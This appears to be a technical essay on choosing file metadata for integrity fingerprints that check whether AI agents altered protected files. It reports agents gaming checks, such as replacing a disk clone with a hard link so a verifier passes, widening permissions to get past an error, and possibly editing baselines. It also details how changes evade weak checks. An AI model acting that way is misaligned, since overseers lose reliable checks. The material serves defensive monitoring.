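# Choosing which file metadata belongs in a protected-state fingerprint

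## File metadata and the fingerprint that records it

A protected-state fingerprint is a record of the files, directories and attributes that a program must not change, which are called the protected state. A checker takes the fingerprint before the program runs and again afterwards, then compares the two to see whether anything changed. The method comes from intrusion detection on Unix machines, where administrators wanted to know which system files an intruder had altered. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes the checker that spread the method to thousands of machines. The method is now also used with AI agents, which are programs that let a language model run commands and edit files on a real computer, often with instructions that certain files are off limits.

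A comparison can cover only what the first recording captured. An agent in *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, had to account for a notes file that the user had reserved. The agent could give the file's final size (89 bytes), permissions and content hash, but the snapshot from the start of the session recorded only that the file was reserved and outside version control. The agent therefore had nothing to compare its values with and did not claim that the file had survived intact.

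### What a file consists of

On Unix-like systems, a file has contents, at least one name, an inode and sometimes extended attributes, and a program can change one of these without changing the others. The contents are the bytes a program gets when it reads the file. The name is stored in a directory. The POSIX standard defines a directory entry, or hard link, as an object that associates a filename with a file, and several entries may lead to the same file (The Open Group, 2024). The inode is the file system's record of the file's type, permissions, owner, group, size, number of links and timestamps. Each inode has a number that is unique only within one file system, according to Debian's Linux manual page *inode(7)*, so a checker that compares inode numbers also has to record the device.

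At least one automatic check has failed because it didn't distinguish a file's name from its inode. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a task that called for a script to clone a disk image. The agent replaced the cloning with `ln -f`, a command that gives an existing file a second name. The verifier tested whether the new file existed and whether its bytes matched the original, and both tests passed. But both names referred to the same inode, so a write through either name would alter both "files". Checking the inode number or the link count would have exposed this.

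Metadata is what the file system stores about a file beyond its contents. Buchholz and Spafford (2004), in *On the role of file system metadata in digital forensics*, define it as all the data that describes the layout and attributes of files and directories, including the pointers to disk blocks. Layout data is of little use in a fingerprint, since a file can move on the disk without affecting its users.

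The most important metadata here is the mode, a number that combines the file's type with twelve bits. The lowest nine are the permission bits, three each for the file's owner, its group and everyone else. Within each set, read counts 4, write 2 and execute 1, which is why people write modes as octal digits.

Extended attributes supplement the inode's standard fields. The Linux manual page *xattr(7)* describes them as name:value pairs associated permanently with files and directories. Linux uses them to store access control lists (permissions for named users and groups beyond the basic three classes), security labels (tags that a system such as SELinux checks before letting a process use a file) and file capabilities (privileges that a process can gain by running the file). The `stat` call, which programs use to read a file's metadata, does not return extended attributes, so a checker has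 to fetch them separately. Otherwise, it will miss a new access control list entry that leaves the mode unchanged.

The Open Group specifies three file timestamps, which record the last data access (atime), the last data modification (mtime) and the last file status change (ctime). Many people misread ctime as creation time, which some file systems store as a separate, fourth value. Writing to a file updates both mtime and ctime, whereas changing its owner, group, link count or mode updates only ctime. According to the manual for GNU's core utilities, this is so that a backup program can tell when a file's permissions have changed and save a fresh copy with the new ones. A file's owner can set atime and mtime to any value, but according to the manual page that Arch Linux distributes, the call that does this also sets ctime to the current time, so ctime can serve as evidence that something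 touched the file.

### The fingerprint as a function

Somebody selects the paths to protect and, for each path, the attributes to compare. The list of attributes is the selection mask. Before the program runs, the checker reads the chosen attributes and stores them as the baseline in a place that the program cannot alter. After the run, the checker reads the same attributes again and compares them with the baseline.

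In symbols, let $P$ be the set of paths, $A(p)$ the mask for path $p$, and $v_0(p,a)$ and $v_1(p,a)$ the values of attribute $a$ before and after the run. For the paths that exist both times, the comparison yields

$$D = \{(p,a) : p \in P,\ a \in A(p),\ v_0(p,a) \neq v_1(p,a)\}$$

and to this the checker adds every path that exists at only one of the two times. The protected state passes if nothing turns up.

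The fingerprint records a file's contents as a hash, a fixed-size number that the checker computes from all the bytes. Kim and Spafford preferred this to keeping a copy of each file, which could double the space the file system needs. (They call the hash itself a "fingerprint", but here it is one entry in a wider record.) The hash has to be long enough to make collisions, where different files share a value, unlikely. When they computed several kinds of hash over 254,686 files, a 16-bit checksum produced more than 24,000 collisions and the 128-bit functions produced none. Deliberate collisions are harder to prevent than accidental ones. On a workstation of the time, an attacker could find a replacement for the system's login program with the same length and the same 16-bit check value in 0.42 seconds, and with the same 32-bit value in four hours. SHA-256, a common choice today, produces a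 256-bit hash.

Storing each attribute as a separate value is better than hashing them all into a single number, even though it takes a few more bytes. With a single hash, a mismatch doesn't show which attribute changed, and one timestamp that keeps changing makes every comparison fail.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent runs under the account that owns a configuration file, `service.conf`. The file's mode is 0644, where the 6 lets the owner read and write, and the two 4s let the group and everyone else read. During the run, the agent hits a permission error in another process, gets past it with `chmod 666 service.conf`, and leaves the file that way. The command turns on bit 0020, which lets the group write, and bit 0002, which lets everyone else write.

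| Attribute | Baseline | After the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 of contents | *h* | *h* | none |
| Size | 412 bytes | 412 bytes | none |
| Owner | agent | agent | none |
| mtime | 09:00 | 09:00 | none |
| Mode | 0644 | 0666 | yes |
| ctime | 09:00 | 14:32 | yes |

Suppose an agent runs `chmod` on a configuration file and changes its mode from 0644 to 0666. A record of the file's content alone will miss the change. Adding the size and modification time doesn't help, because `chmod` changes neither. A record that includes the mode shows the change, and an administrator can tell from it that any account that can reach the file's directory may now rewrite the configuration. The ctime also differs, but by itself it shows only that something about the file changed. If another user rewrites the file a week later, its hash will change, but the agent's run will already have ended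 with a clean result.

A mode change can also do damage by removing access. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on the files that hold an agent's own memory, instructions and settings. One of the four mechanisms it describes, called Deny, changes the permission bits so that later reads fail, but leaves the contents intact. If the agent's software treats an unreadable instruction file as missing and continues with defaults, the effect on the agent's decisions can be comparable to that of an edit.

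Such operations are not unusual for agents. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which analyses agent systems by the authority they exercise, lists 24 outcomes under file permissions and metadata. These include changing a script's mode from 0600 to 0700 and changing a file's group. Both leave the file's contents unchanged, so a hash of the contents does not detect them.

### Coverage and noise

Adding attributes to the mask never lowers coverage, the share of important changes that the fingerprint detects, because a longer mask catches every difference that a shorter one catches. For the same reason, it never reduces noise, meaning differences that are irrelevant to what the check protects. Recording every attribute therefore maximizes both coverage and noise, and somebody has to read the larger set $D$ that results.

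How much coverage and how many false alarms an attribute adds depends on the file's role. A configuration file's mode hardly ever changes in ordinary use, so recording it adds coverage with almost no false alarms. The same file's access time may change just because a service read its settings. For a log file, the content hash causes false alarms because the file is meant to grow, but the owner and mode should stay the same. A single mask for the whole disk will therefore be wrong for some files.

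Noise also reduces coverage in practice, because a reader may well miss a dangerous change that the report contains. Kim and Spafford describe an administrator who has to search for dangerous ownership changes among reports of thousands of files whose access time changed.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers a similar problem in operational workflows, where a change in a case's data can invalidate an earlier approval. In a scripted replay, a fingerprint of the whole case state led to 74 repeat decisions and five unnecessary cancellations of approvals, while a fingerprint restricted to the fields that bear on the decision led to neither. The counts don't carry over from workflow records to files, but the mechanism does. The narrow fingerprint has the same weakness in both settings, because it depends on someone having declared the right fields. Operators find out about noise on the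 first day, but they may never find out about an attribute that nobody recorded.

### Two meanings of "unchanged"

If the agent in the example had set `service.conf` back to 0644 before it finished, the hash and the mode would both match. Whether the file then counts as unchanged depends on how "unchanged" is defined.

A protected-state guarantee can mean either that the final state equals the initial one or that nothing changed at any point during the run. The first is usually enough for a file that nobody uses until the run is over. The second matters when other processes are active during the run. Unix checks permissions when a process opens a file, so another user's process that opened `service.conf` for writing while the mode was 0666 can keep writing after the mode has returned to 0644, even after the checker has made its second recording.

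Two snapshots support the first promise directly and the second only by inference. Buchholz and Spafford write that a snapshot reflects the state at a discrete point in time, from which an investigator might draw conclusions about what happened between that point and the next. Attributes therefore serve two purposes. A difference in a state attribute, such as the mode, counts by itself as a change to the protected state. The checker records an evidence attribute because a change in it shows that something touched the file, even if everything else has been restored. In the tidied-up example, ctime is the only entry in the table that would still differ.

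Rules for agents often prohibit an act even if the agent later reverses it. The rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tells its auditor to look for any permission, flag, ownership or ACL change on a protected path, which includes changes that are later reversed. Grading only the final state would miss those. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found breaches of procedure in agent sessions that had perfect scores on a benchmark that checks the final database and the agent's closing message. In one kind of breach, the agent did arithmetic in prose where the rules required a calculator tool.

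Some misconduct leaves the state unchanged. In one trace from *AgentEval* (2026), an agent sent a request that named the wrong party as resolver, the simulated environment rejected it, and the digests of the state before and after were identical. Detecting an attempt that had no effect requires a log of requests, because a fingerprint will miss it whichever file attributes it includes.

### What the checked program can reach

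A fingerprint's reliability depends on how well the checked program is separated from the checker. We assume that the program, which need not be malicious, runs as an ordinary user. It may own some of the protected files, as it did in the example, and can then do anything to them that an owner can, including changing their modes and resetting their access and modification times. It cannot write to the baseline, replace the checker or interfere with the kernel, which supplies the metadata for both recordings.

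Chen and colleagues also assume, for their defences, that the agent runs under an unprivileged account, while the monitoring, the backups and their storage run under another account that the agent cannot write to. They tested the value of this separation by comparing backups under the agent's own account with backups under a protected one. Both restored a file after an ordinary corruption, but when the attack also destroyed whatever backups the agent could reach, only the protected ones survived. A baseline in the agent's home directory is as exposed as the backups that were lost, with the further risk that an agent could quietly edit it to match the altered files.

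Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the baseline on read-only media or a closely controlled server, and protecting the checker with the same care. They saw no harm in letting anyone read the database, because it held nothing an intruder could use to defeat the check. That reasoning holds for hashes but is weaker for the selection mask, since anyone who reads the mask can learn exactly which attributes will not be compared.

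If the program has root access, which overrides file permissions, it can rewrite the baseline, replace the checker, or alter the raw disk beneath the file system. A comparison that finds no differences then doesn't prove that the protected state is unchanged.

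## What each attribute controls, according to the operating system

The Linux kernel applies a different rule to almost every file attribute, so a program without root access can change some attributes but not others. The owner of a file can change its mode but can't give the file to another user, while anyone who can write to a file can attach certain extended attributes to it. Knowing these rules helps in choosing a selection mask, because they show what harm a change can do while the contents stay identical, and whether the checked program could have made the change itself.

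A checker needs several system calls to collect the attributes, because `lstat` alone misses about half of those described below. The `lstat` call returns the type, mode, owner, group, link count and device numbers. The checker lists extended attribute names with `listxattr` and reads each value with `getxattr`. It reads the text of a symbolic link with `readlink` and the inode flags with an `ioctl` call.

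### File type and mode

The highest bits of the mode number hold the file's type. The Linux manual page *inode(7)* lists seven types: regular file, directory, symbolic link, character device, block device, named pipe and socket. A regular file with permissions 0644 has the full mode 0100644.

No system call converts an existing file from one type to another, so a new type at an old path means that somebody replaced the file. A content hash can miss the replacement. If a named pipe takes the place of a configuration file, a process at the other end can supply the original bytes when the checker reads the pipe and different bytes when the service does. A checker should therefore check the type before opening a file, and hash only regular files.

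The twelve bits below the file type are the mode bits, and nine of them are permission bits. On a directory, "execute" permission means search, the right to reach the entries inside. Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities. According to the Linux manual pages' *chmod(2)*, a process can change a file's mode only if it runs as the file's owner or has CAP_FOWNER.

The other three bits are setuid (04000), setgid (02000) and sticky (01000). Setuid makes a program run with the powers of the file's owner instead of the person who started it. Suppose root owns a text editor with mode 0755. If somebody changes the mode to 4755, anyone who starts the editor can edit nearly any file on the machine, even though the editor's bytes haven't changed. Setgid does the same with the file's group.

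On a directory, setgid makes new files inside take the directory's group, and new subdirectories get the bit too. A team might rely on this to share its work. If the bit disappears, existing files keep their group, but new ones will usually get their creator's group, and colleagues may be unable to open them.

On Linux, depending on the file system, the kernel also clears setuid and setgid when a process without the CAP_FSETID capability writes to the file. An agent that edits its own setuid program and then restores the original bytes can therefore leave the file with its original hash but with mode 0755 instead of 4755. If an unprivileged owner who doesn't belong to the file's group tries to restore setgid, `chmod` clears the bit and still returns success. Confirming that the bit was restored therefore requires reading the mode again, not just checking a log of successful commands.

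Network file systems complicate the second reading. NFS clients can cache file attributes, so a checker on a different machine from the agent could read an old mode after the agent has widened a file's permissions.

### Owner and group

Changing a file's owner requires the CAP_CHOWN capability, according to the Linux manual page *chown(2)*. An unprivileged owner can't make another user the file's owner, but can change its group to any group the owner belongs to.

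A file's owner can expose it by changing only its group. Suppose the agent's account owns `keys.conf`, which has mode 0640 and belongs to the three-member group `ops`. The account is also in `users`, which includes everybody. After `chgrp users keys.conf`, everybody can read the keys, because the 4 in 0640 gives read access to whichever group the file has. The mode is still 0640 and the hash still matches.

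Changing a file's owner does more damage than changing its group, because the new owner can change the mode and the ACL. An unprivileged program can't change the owner directly. If a protected file has a different owner after an unprivileged run, the program most likely replaced it with a new file, which belongs to the account that created it.

The owner field doesn't identify who changed a file. Buchholz and Spafford warn against treating everything with a user's identifier as the result of that user's actions, because the identifiers exist for access control. If another user rewrites a file with mode 0666, the owner stays the same.

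The inode stores the owner and group as numbers, so a fingerprint should record numbers too. The names come from account databases such as `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, and an administrator can rename a group without affecting access. Adding an account to `ops` in `/etc/group` is more dangerous, because it lets that account read `keys.conf` without changing any of the file's attributes. The account databases therefore belong among the protected paths.

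### Access control lists and the mask

A file's owner may add entries for named users and groups to its ACL, and so may a process with CAP_FOWNER.

Once an ACL has a named entry, the group digit of the mode changes its meaning. According to the Linux manual pages' *acl(5)*, such an ACL must also have a mask, which is the most that any named user, named group or the owning group can receive. (This mask is part of the file's permissions and has nothing to do with a checker's selection mask.) For each of those entries, the kernel combines the entry's permissions $p$ with the mask $m$ bit by bit:

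$$p_{\text{effective}} = p \wedge m$$

The middle digit of the mode then shows $m$ and no longer shows what the owning group has.

Suppose `salaries.csv` belongs to the group `finance`, which can only read it, and its owner has given a colleague, Omar, write access.

| ACL entry | Permissions in the entry | After applying the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | `rw-` (6) | `rw-` (6), the mask doesn't apply |
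| User Omar | `rw-` (6) | `rw-` (6) |
| Group `finance` | `r--` (4) | `r--` (4) |
| Mask | `rw-` (6) | |
| Others | `---` (0) | `---` (0), the mask doesn't apply |

The command `ls -l` lists this file as `-rw-rw----+`, which is mode 0660. The middle 6 is the ACL mask, and the `finance` group's own entry is 4. The group's effective permission is 4 AND 6, or in binary 100 AND 110 = 100, which is 4. The group's entry therefore lets members read the file but not write to it. The plus sign is the only indication in the listing that the file has an ACL.

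If somebody raises the group's entry from 4 to 6, all of `finance` gains write access. The mode stays 0660, so a fingerprint of the contents, owner, group and mode does not change.

An ACL change can also give another user access without changing the file's mode. For example, if a file has mode 0640 and no named entries, adding a read entry for Omar and setting the mask to 4 leaves the mode at 0640. Omar can then read the file even though he is neither its owner nor in its group.

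An ACL entry can also take access away. The kernel checks the owner's entry first, then named users, then groups, and then others. If a named user matches, that entry decides access, even if it grants nothing. On a file with mode 0644, which everybody can read, an empty entry for the account `monitor` locks out that account while every other account can still read the file. With the mask at 4, the mode remains 0644. This is a more selective version of the Deny attack that Chen and colleagues described.

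A fingerprint should store the entries themselves and leave out the effective permissions. Running `chmod 600 salaries.csv` sets the mask to 0, so Omar loses access, but his entry still has the value 6. A later `chmod 660`, perhaps meant for the finance group, makes his entry effective again. The Linux manual pages include an example in which a user's entry grants read and write permission, but a mask of `r--` limits her to reading.

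All of this applies to the POSIX-style ACLs that Linux uses. *What is the "mask" in Unix (and Linux) ACLs?* notes that the NFSv4-style ACLs on macOS, FreeBSD and Solaris work differently and have no mask. A checker written for Linux needs separate code on those systems.

Directories can have a second list, called the default ACL. The kernel copies it to each new file created in the directory, removing any permissions that the creating program didn't request. The default ACL doesn't affect who can use the directory itself. Where one exists, the kernel ignores the process's umask, the setting that a program normally uses to keep its new files private.

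Suppose a service with umask 077 creates a log file and requests mode 0666. Without a default ACL, the umask removes all access for the group and others, and the log gets mode 0600. If the directory has a default ACL with the owner and mask at 6 and others at 4, the log gets mode 0664, and everyone who can reach it can read it. An agent that adds this default ACL doesn't change existing files. The exposure begins with the next log file, which may not appear until after the agent's run, so the fingerprint has to include the default ACL of each protected directory.

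### Security labels and file capabilities

SELinux adds access rules to the ones above. A system-wide policy determines which processes may use files with a given label, and both the permissions and the policy must allow an access. SELinux stores each file's label in the `security.selinux` extended attribute.

Changing a label can widen access or remove it. If a web server's user has permission to read a private key and only the policy on the key's label blocks it, a new label can let the server read the key. A wrong label on a web page stops the server from reading it, even if the page's mode is 0644. Pages often get the wrong label by accident, because a file moved from a home directory usually keeps its old label.

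The SELinux policy determines who may change a label. If no security module is running, only processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a capability close to full root access, can write in the `security` namespace, according to *xattr(7)*. An edit to the policy can change what a label permits without changing the label itself, so a fingerprint that includes labels can miss it. Where labels matter, the policy files need protection as well.

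File capabilities are more dangerous than their obscurity suggests. They let an administrator give a program one of root's powers without making it run as root. According to the Linux manual pages' *capabilities(7)*, Linux has supported them since kernel 2.6.24 and stores them in the attribute `security.capability`. The attribute has a permitted set, an inheritable set and a single "effective" bit. When a process starts the program, the kernel calculates the capabilities it may use as

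$$P'_{\text{perm}} = (P_{\text{inh}} \cap F_{\text{inh}}) \cup (F_{\text{perm}} \cap P_{\text{bound}}) \cup P'_{\text{amb}}$$

$P$ refers to the process and $F$ to the file, and a prime marks a value after the program starts. The bounding set $P_{\text{bound}}$ limits which capabilities a process can gain from a file. The ambient set $P_{\text{amb}}$ holds capabilities that a process keeps when it starts an ordinary program, but the kernel empties this set when the program file has its own capabilities.

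Take an archiving tool with mode 0755, and suppose somebody puts CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE in its permitted set and turns on the effective bit. An ordinary user's process typically has an empty inheritable set and a full bounding set. The first and last terms then vanish, which leaves

$$P'_{\text{perm}} = F_{\text{perm}} = \{\text{CAP\_DAC\_OVERRIDE}\}$$

Because the effective bit is on, the capability applies immediately. It bypasses the permission checks for reading, writing and executing files, so anyone who runs the tool can read and overwrite other people's files. Adding the capability doesn't change the tool's contents, mode or owner. An ordinary listing shows setuid as part of the mode, but it doesn't show file capabilities.

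Adding a file capability to a program requires CAP_SETFCAP, which an agent under an ordinary account shouldn't have, but removing one can be easier. According to *chown(2)*, the kernel clears a program's file capabilities whenever anyone changes its owner or group. If the agent's account owns a network tool that needs a capability, the agent can change the tool's group and then change it back. The tool's hash, mode, owner and group then all match the baseline, but the tool no longer works.

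A file's capability attribute can read differently inside and outside a container even if nobody has changed the file. Since kernel 4.14, a capability that a process sets inside a container can include an extra number that identifies the container's root user. When a process inside that container reads the attribute, the kernel omits the number and returns a shorter value. The checker should therefore take both the baseline and the later reading inside the container, or both outside it.

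### Inode flags

Inode flags change how the file system treats a file. The two that matter most are immutable and append-only. According to the Linux manual page *ioctl_iflags(2)*, the immutable flag prevents any change to a file's contents or metadata, and the append-only flag allows a file to be opened for writing only in append mode. Both restrictions apply even to root, although a process with the CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE capability can clear the flags first.

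An administrator might make a configuration file immutable and a log append-only. Clearing these flags does no immediate damage, but the next intruder with root access can then edit the configuration or delete earlier lines from the log without having to remove the flags first. Setting a flag can also do harm. If a certificate file becomes immutable, the renewal program can't replace the certificate when it expires.

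The fingerprint still needs a content hash even when the immutable flag matches. According to *chattr(1)* in the Linux manual pages, setting the immutable or append-only flag doesn't stop a process that already has the file open for writing. An agent that opened the file before the administrator set the flag can keep changing it.

A file's owner can change some of the other flags without special privileges. One is no-dump, which marks the file for the backup program `dump` to skip. The file looks and works as before, so its absence from the backups may go unnoticed until somebody needs to restore it. Another flag stops the kernel from updating the access time, which weakens that timestamp as evidence.

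Comparing every flag would be a mistake, because the file system itself manages several of them to record how it stores data, such as whether a small file's data is inside the inode or whether a directory has an index. The verity flag is worth comparing, unlike the other flags that `chattr` can't change. Nobody can write to a file with this flag, and the file system checks all data read from it against a cryptographic hash. If someone replaces the file with an ordinary copy, the contents still match, but the file system no longer checks them. A sensible selection is immutable, append-only, no-dump and verity, on files where each one could matter. Directories need checking too, because new files inherit most flags from their parent directory.

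### Other extended attributes, and recording them by name

Linux divides extended attributes into four namespaces. File capabilities and SELinux labels are in `security`, and ACLs are in `system`. The remaining two are `trusted`, which only processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can see, and `user`, which is open to ordinary programs.

Writing a `user` attribute usually requires only write permission on the file, so people other than the owner can do it. The harm depends on which programs read the attribute. Programs can store a file's type or character encoding there, and one that relies on `user.mime_type` might treat a text file as executable. If nothing on the machine reads these attributes, changing them doesn't affect how the file behaves, but someone can still hide data in them. Linux allows up to 64 kB per value, although ext4 requires all of a file's attributes to fit in one block of at most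 4096 bytes. Comparing these attributes on a protected file takes little effort.

Recording the important extended attributes by name is better than copying every name and value. Copying everything would catch changes to ACLs, labels and capabilities, since all three are extended attributes.

- The result is readable. "Omar gained write access" is much easier to act on than a change in the binary value of `system.posix_acl_access`.
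- An administrator can treat them differently. After a planned change of SELinux labels across the whole machine, it makes sense to accept the new labels without also accepting new ACLs.
- A missing reading is easier to notice. An unprivileged checker gets a list without the `trusted` attributes, and a raw copy of that list looks complete.

AIDE, a free integrity checker, also treats ACLs, SELinux labels, capabilities and inode flags as separate attributes from the general set. A raw copy is still worth keeping for attributes that aren't recorded separately, but the checker should leave the separately recorded ones out of it. Otherwise, one new ACL entry will appear as two differences, or three if the mask also changes the mode.

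### Symbolic links, hard links and device files

A symbolic link is a file whose contents are the path of another file. Most operations on a link follow it to that other file. According to Debian's manual page on path resolution, `stat` returns metadata for the other file, whereas `lstat` returns metadata for the link itself. If a checker opens a link and hashes what it reads, it hashes the contents of the other file.

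Suppose a service reads its settings through a link called `current.conf`, which points to `/srv/app/prod.conf`. The agent copies the settings to `/tmp/app/prod.conf`, deletes the link and creates a new one that points to the copy. The same account owns the old and new links.

| Recorded for `current.conf` | Baseline | After the run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 after following the link | *h* | *h* | none |
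| Type of the link | symbolic link | symbolic link | none |
| Mode of the link | 0777 | 0777 | none |
| Size of the link | 18 bytes | 18 bytes | none |
| Text of the link | `/srv/app/prod.conf` | `/tmp/app/prod.conf` | yes |

The hash matches because the two files have the same contents. The size matches because a link's size is the length of its text, and both paths have 18 characters. The mode matches too, since *symlink(7)* in the Linux manual pages gives the permissions of an ordinary symbolic link as always 0777, and Linux never uses them. Only the link's text differs. From then on, the service takes its settings from a file that the agent controls and can edit at any time after the check.

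If `current.conf` is a symbolic link to `prod.conf`, recording only the link's text misses edits to `prod.conf`, because they don't change the link. It also misses permission changes. `chmod` follows links, so `chmod 666 current.conf` changes the mode of `prod.conf`, not of the link. Both paths therefore belong in the fingerprint, the link with its text and the real file with its hash and permissions.

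A symbolic link's owner matters less than a file's owner. It affects who may remove or rename the link in a sticky directory, and whether Linux will follow the link when the `fs.protected_symlinks` setting is on. The owner takes little work to record, but the link's mode adds nothing to the fingerprint.

A second hard link to a file may bypass a directory that was protecting the file. Suppose `report.txt` has mode 0644 and is in a directory with mode 0700, which only the agent's account can enter. Other users can't reach the file, even though its own mode lets them read it. If the agent creates a second hard link to it in a shared directory on the same file system, other users can read the file through that link. The link count goes from 1 to 2, and the contents, owner and mode stay the same.

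Deleting the original name doesn't undo this, because the file still exists under the other name. The link count doesn't show where the other name is, so the checker has to search the file system for the same inode number to find it. The count also stays the same if somebody removes one name and adds another, so it can supplement the list of protected paths but not replace it.

Device files hold no data. The kernel uses their major and minor numbers to identify the device. On Linux, `/dev/urandom`, which supplies random bytes, is a character device with major number 1 and minor number 9. `/dev/zero`, which supplies only zeros, is a character device with numbers 1 and 5. Both normally have mode 0666 and belong to root. If somebody replaces `/dev/urandom` with a device file that has the numbers of `/dev/zero`, the name, type, mode and owner still match the baseline, but a program that uses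 it to create encryption keys will get zeros. Creating such a file requires the capability CAP_MKNOD, so the risk mostly comes from privileged programs. A checker should compare the numbers and not hash the device, because reading `/dev/zero` never ends.

### Why the parent directory belongs in the fingerprint

A file's own permissions protect its contents but not its name. Anyone with write and search permission on its directory can usually delete the file, rename it or put another in its place.

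Suppose root owns `/srv/app/service.conf` with mode 0644, and the agent's account owns the directory `/srv/app`. The agent can't write to the file, but it can create `new.conf` in the same directory and rename it to `service.conf`, replacing the original. The service will read the new file the next time it starts.

In that case, the fingerprint of `service.conf` would show the change. But suppose the agent only changes the mode of `/srv/app` from 0755 to 0777. Every attribute of `service.conf` still matches, including its hash, but any account that can reach the directory can now replace the file. If another user does so a day later, the agent's run will already have passed. The directory's mode is the only attribute in the mask that records what the agent did.

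A directory's owner matters because the owner can change the mode at any time. Its access ACL also matters because a named entry can grant write permission to one account and, as with files, the mode may not show that entry.

The sticky bit restricts write permission on a directory so that only a file's owner, the directory's owner or a privileged process can rename or delete that file. The GNU documentation on manpagez describes the bit as common on directories that everyone can write to, such as `/tmp`. Changing `/tmp` from 1777 to 0777 therefore lets every user delete or replace other users' files there.

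The same argument applies to every directory above the immediate parent. Anyone who can write to `/srv` can usually rename `/srv/app` and create a new directory with the same name. This works even if `service.conf` is immutable, because moving the directory doesn't change the file inside. The path could also go through a symbolic link higher up, which `lstat` would follow, since it follows every link except one in the last part of the path. A fingerprint should therefore include the type, mode, owner, group and ACL of every directory from the protected file up to the root, along with the target path stored in any symbolic link on the way. This adds only a few entries, since most protected files share the same parent directories.

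The fingerprint should also include the list of names in a directory if programs use everything there. Many services load every file in a settings directory, so a new file can override the old ones without changing them.

The following table gives the case for treating each attribute as a state attribute.

| Attribute | What it controls | Case for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| File type | How the kernel treats the path | Always; a pipe or link can stand in for a file and supply the same bytes |
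| Permission bits | Who may read, write and execute, or search a directory | Always; one command can expose a file or make it unreadable |
| Setuid and setgid | Whose powers a program runs with; the group of new files in a directory | Always; they can give any user root's powers, and can vanish after a write |
| Sticky bit | Who may delete or rename files in a shared directory | Always for directories |
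| Owner | Who may change the mode and ACL | Always; a new owner often means a replaced file |
| Group | Which accounts the group permissions apply to | Always; an unprivileged owner can change it and leave the mode the same |
| Access ACL | Permissions for named users and groups | Always where the file system supports ACLs; the mode can hide a new entry |
| Default ACL | Initial permissions of new files in a directory | Always for directories; the harm appears only with later files |
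| SELinux label | Which processes the policy allows to use the file | Where SELinux is in use, together with the policy files |
| File capabilities | Which of root's powers a program receives | Always for programs; an ordinary listing doesn't show them |
| Inode flags | Whether the file accepts changes, and whether `dump` backs it up | Immutable, append-only, no-dump and verity; leave out flags that describe storage |
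| Other extended attributes | Whatever the programs that read them decide | Worth the small cost on protected files; essential if a program relies on them |
| Symbolic link text | Which file a path leads to | Always for links; a hash of the target misses a redirection to a copy |
| Hard link count | How many names the file has | For regular files; a second name can bypass a closed directory |
| Device numbers | Which device a device file opens | Always for device files, which have no contents to hash |
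| Parent directories' type, mode, owner, group and ACL | Who can replace the file or redirect its path | Always, up to the root directory |

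## Attributes that change during ordinary use

A file's mode and owner normally stay the same until somebody changes them. Reading the file can change its access time, and saving it in a text editor can change its inode number even if the text is the same. Most attributes that change this easily can still reveal changes that a content hash misses.

### Access time

Thierry and Müller (2022), in *A Systematic Approach to Understanding MACB Timestamps on Unix-like Systems*, ran experiments to find which operations update which timestamps. Their program read a file's timestamps, waited 1.1 seconds, performed one operation, waited again and reread the timestamps. Reading or executing a file updated its atime.

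Hashing a file requires reading it, which can update its atime, so a checker can cause a difference that it later reports. Suppose the checker calls `lstat` at 14:00, stores an atime of 09:00, and then hashes the file, which changes the atime to 14:00. At the next check, the stored and current values differ even if no other program has run. The same happens with every other file the checker hashed.

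To avoid this, the checker should hash the file before reading its metadata for the baseline, and read the metadata before hashing for the second recording. Linux also lets a program open a file with the flag `O_NOATIME`, which leaves the atime unchanged, but only the file's owner or a process with `CAP_FOWNER` may use it.

Updating the atime at every read is also slow, because each read then causes a write to the inode. Red Hat's *Configuring atime Updates* recommends reducing or stopping the updates where performance matters, since few applications use the atime. An administrator does this with an option when mounting the file system, which means attaching it to the directory tree. The Linux manual page *mount(8)* describes four options that matter here:

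- `strictatime` updates the atime at every read.
- `noatime` never updates it on a read, for files or directories.
- `nodiratime` stops the updates for directories only.
- `relatime` updates it at some reads and has been the default behaviour since Linux 2.6.30.

The `noatime` option behaves slightly differently across systems. Thierry and Müller found that the OpenBSD kernel still updates the atime when the mtime or ctime is also due for an update.

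The rule for `relatime` takes the three timestamps that the file has just before the read. Let $a$ be its atime, $m$ its mtime, $c$ its ctime and $t$ the time of the read. Ge (2023), in *[PATCH] fs/inode*, a small correction to the kernel's source code, reproduces the function that makes the decision. The kernel sets the atime to $t$ if at least one of these conditions holds:

$$m \ge a, \qquad c \ge a, \qquad t - a \ge 24 \times 60 \times 60 \text{ seconds}$$

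The first two conditions support programs such as the mail reader mutt, which need to know whether anyone has read a file since it last changed. The third keeps the atime no more than about a day behind the latest read.

Here is how the rule works for a file that somebody creates on Monday at 09:00, when all three timestamps are the same.

| Time | Event | Condition that holds | atime afterwards |
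|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Read | mtime equals atime | Monday 10:00 |
| Monday 11:00 | Read | none | Monday 10:00 |
| Monday 12:00 | `chmod` | not a read; ctime becomes 12:00 | Monday 10:00 |
| Monday 13:00 | Read | ctime is later than atime | Monday 13:00 |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Read | none; atime is 23 hours old | Monday 13:00 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Read | atime is 25 hours old | Tuesday 14:00 |

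Only three of the five reads changed the atime. A checker that took its baseline on Monday at 10:30 and compared at 11:30 would miss the read at 11:00. If it took the baseline at 12:30 and compared at 13:30, it would report a difference caused by a single read. So with the default option, the atime still produces false alarms, and a matching atime doesn't prove that nobody read the file.

### Inode number

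Saving a file can change its inode number, because many programs save by replacing the file. Suppose `service.conf` has inode number 501. An editor writes the new text to a temporary file in the same directory, which gets inode number 502, and then renames the temporary file to `service.conf`. The inode number of `service.conf` is now 502, even if the user saved without changing anything. With this method, programs that open the file see either the complete old version or the complete new one, whereas a crash during a direct write could leave half a file.

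Thierry and Müller tested 15 text editors on Ubuntu, one of them (Vim) with two settings. In eight of the 16 cases, saving gave the file a new creation time, which means the editor had replaced the file. Emacs and gedit work this way, while nano and Visual Studio Code write directly to the existing file. Vim did one or the other depending on its settings, so knowing which editor was used isn't always enough to predict whether the inode number will change.

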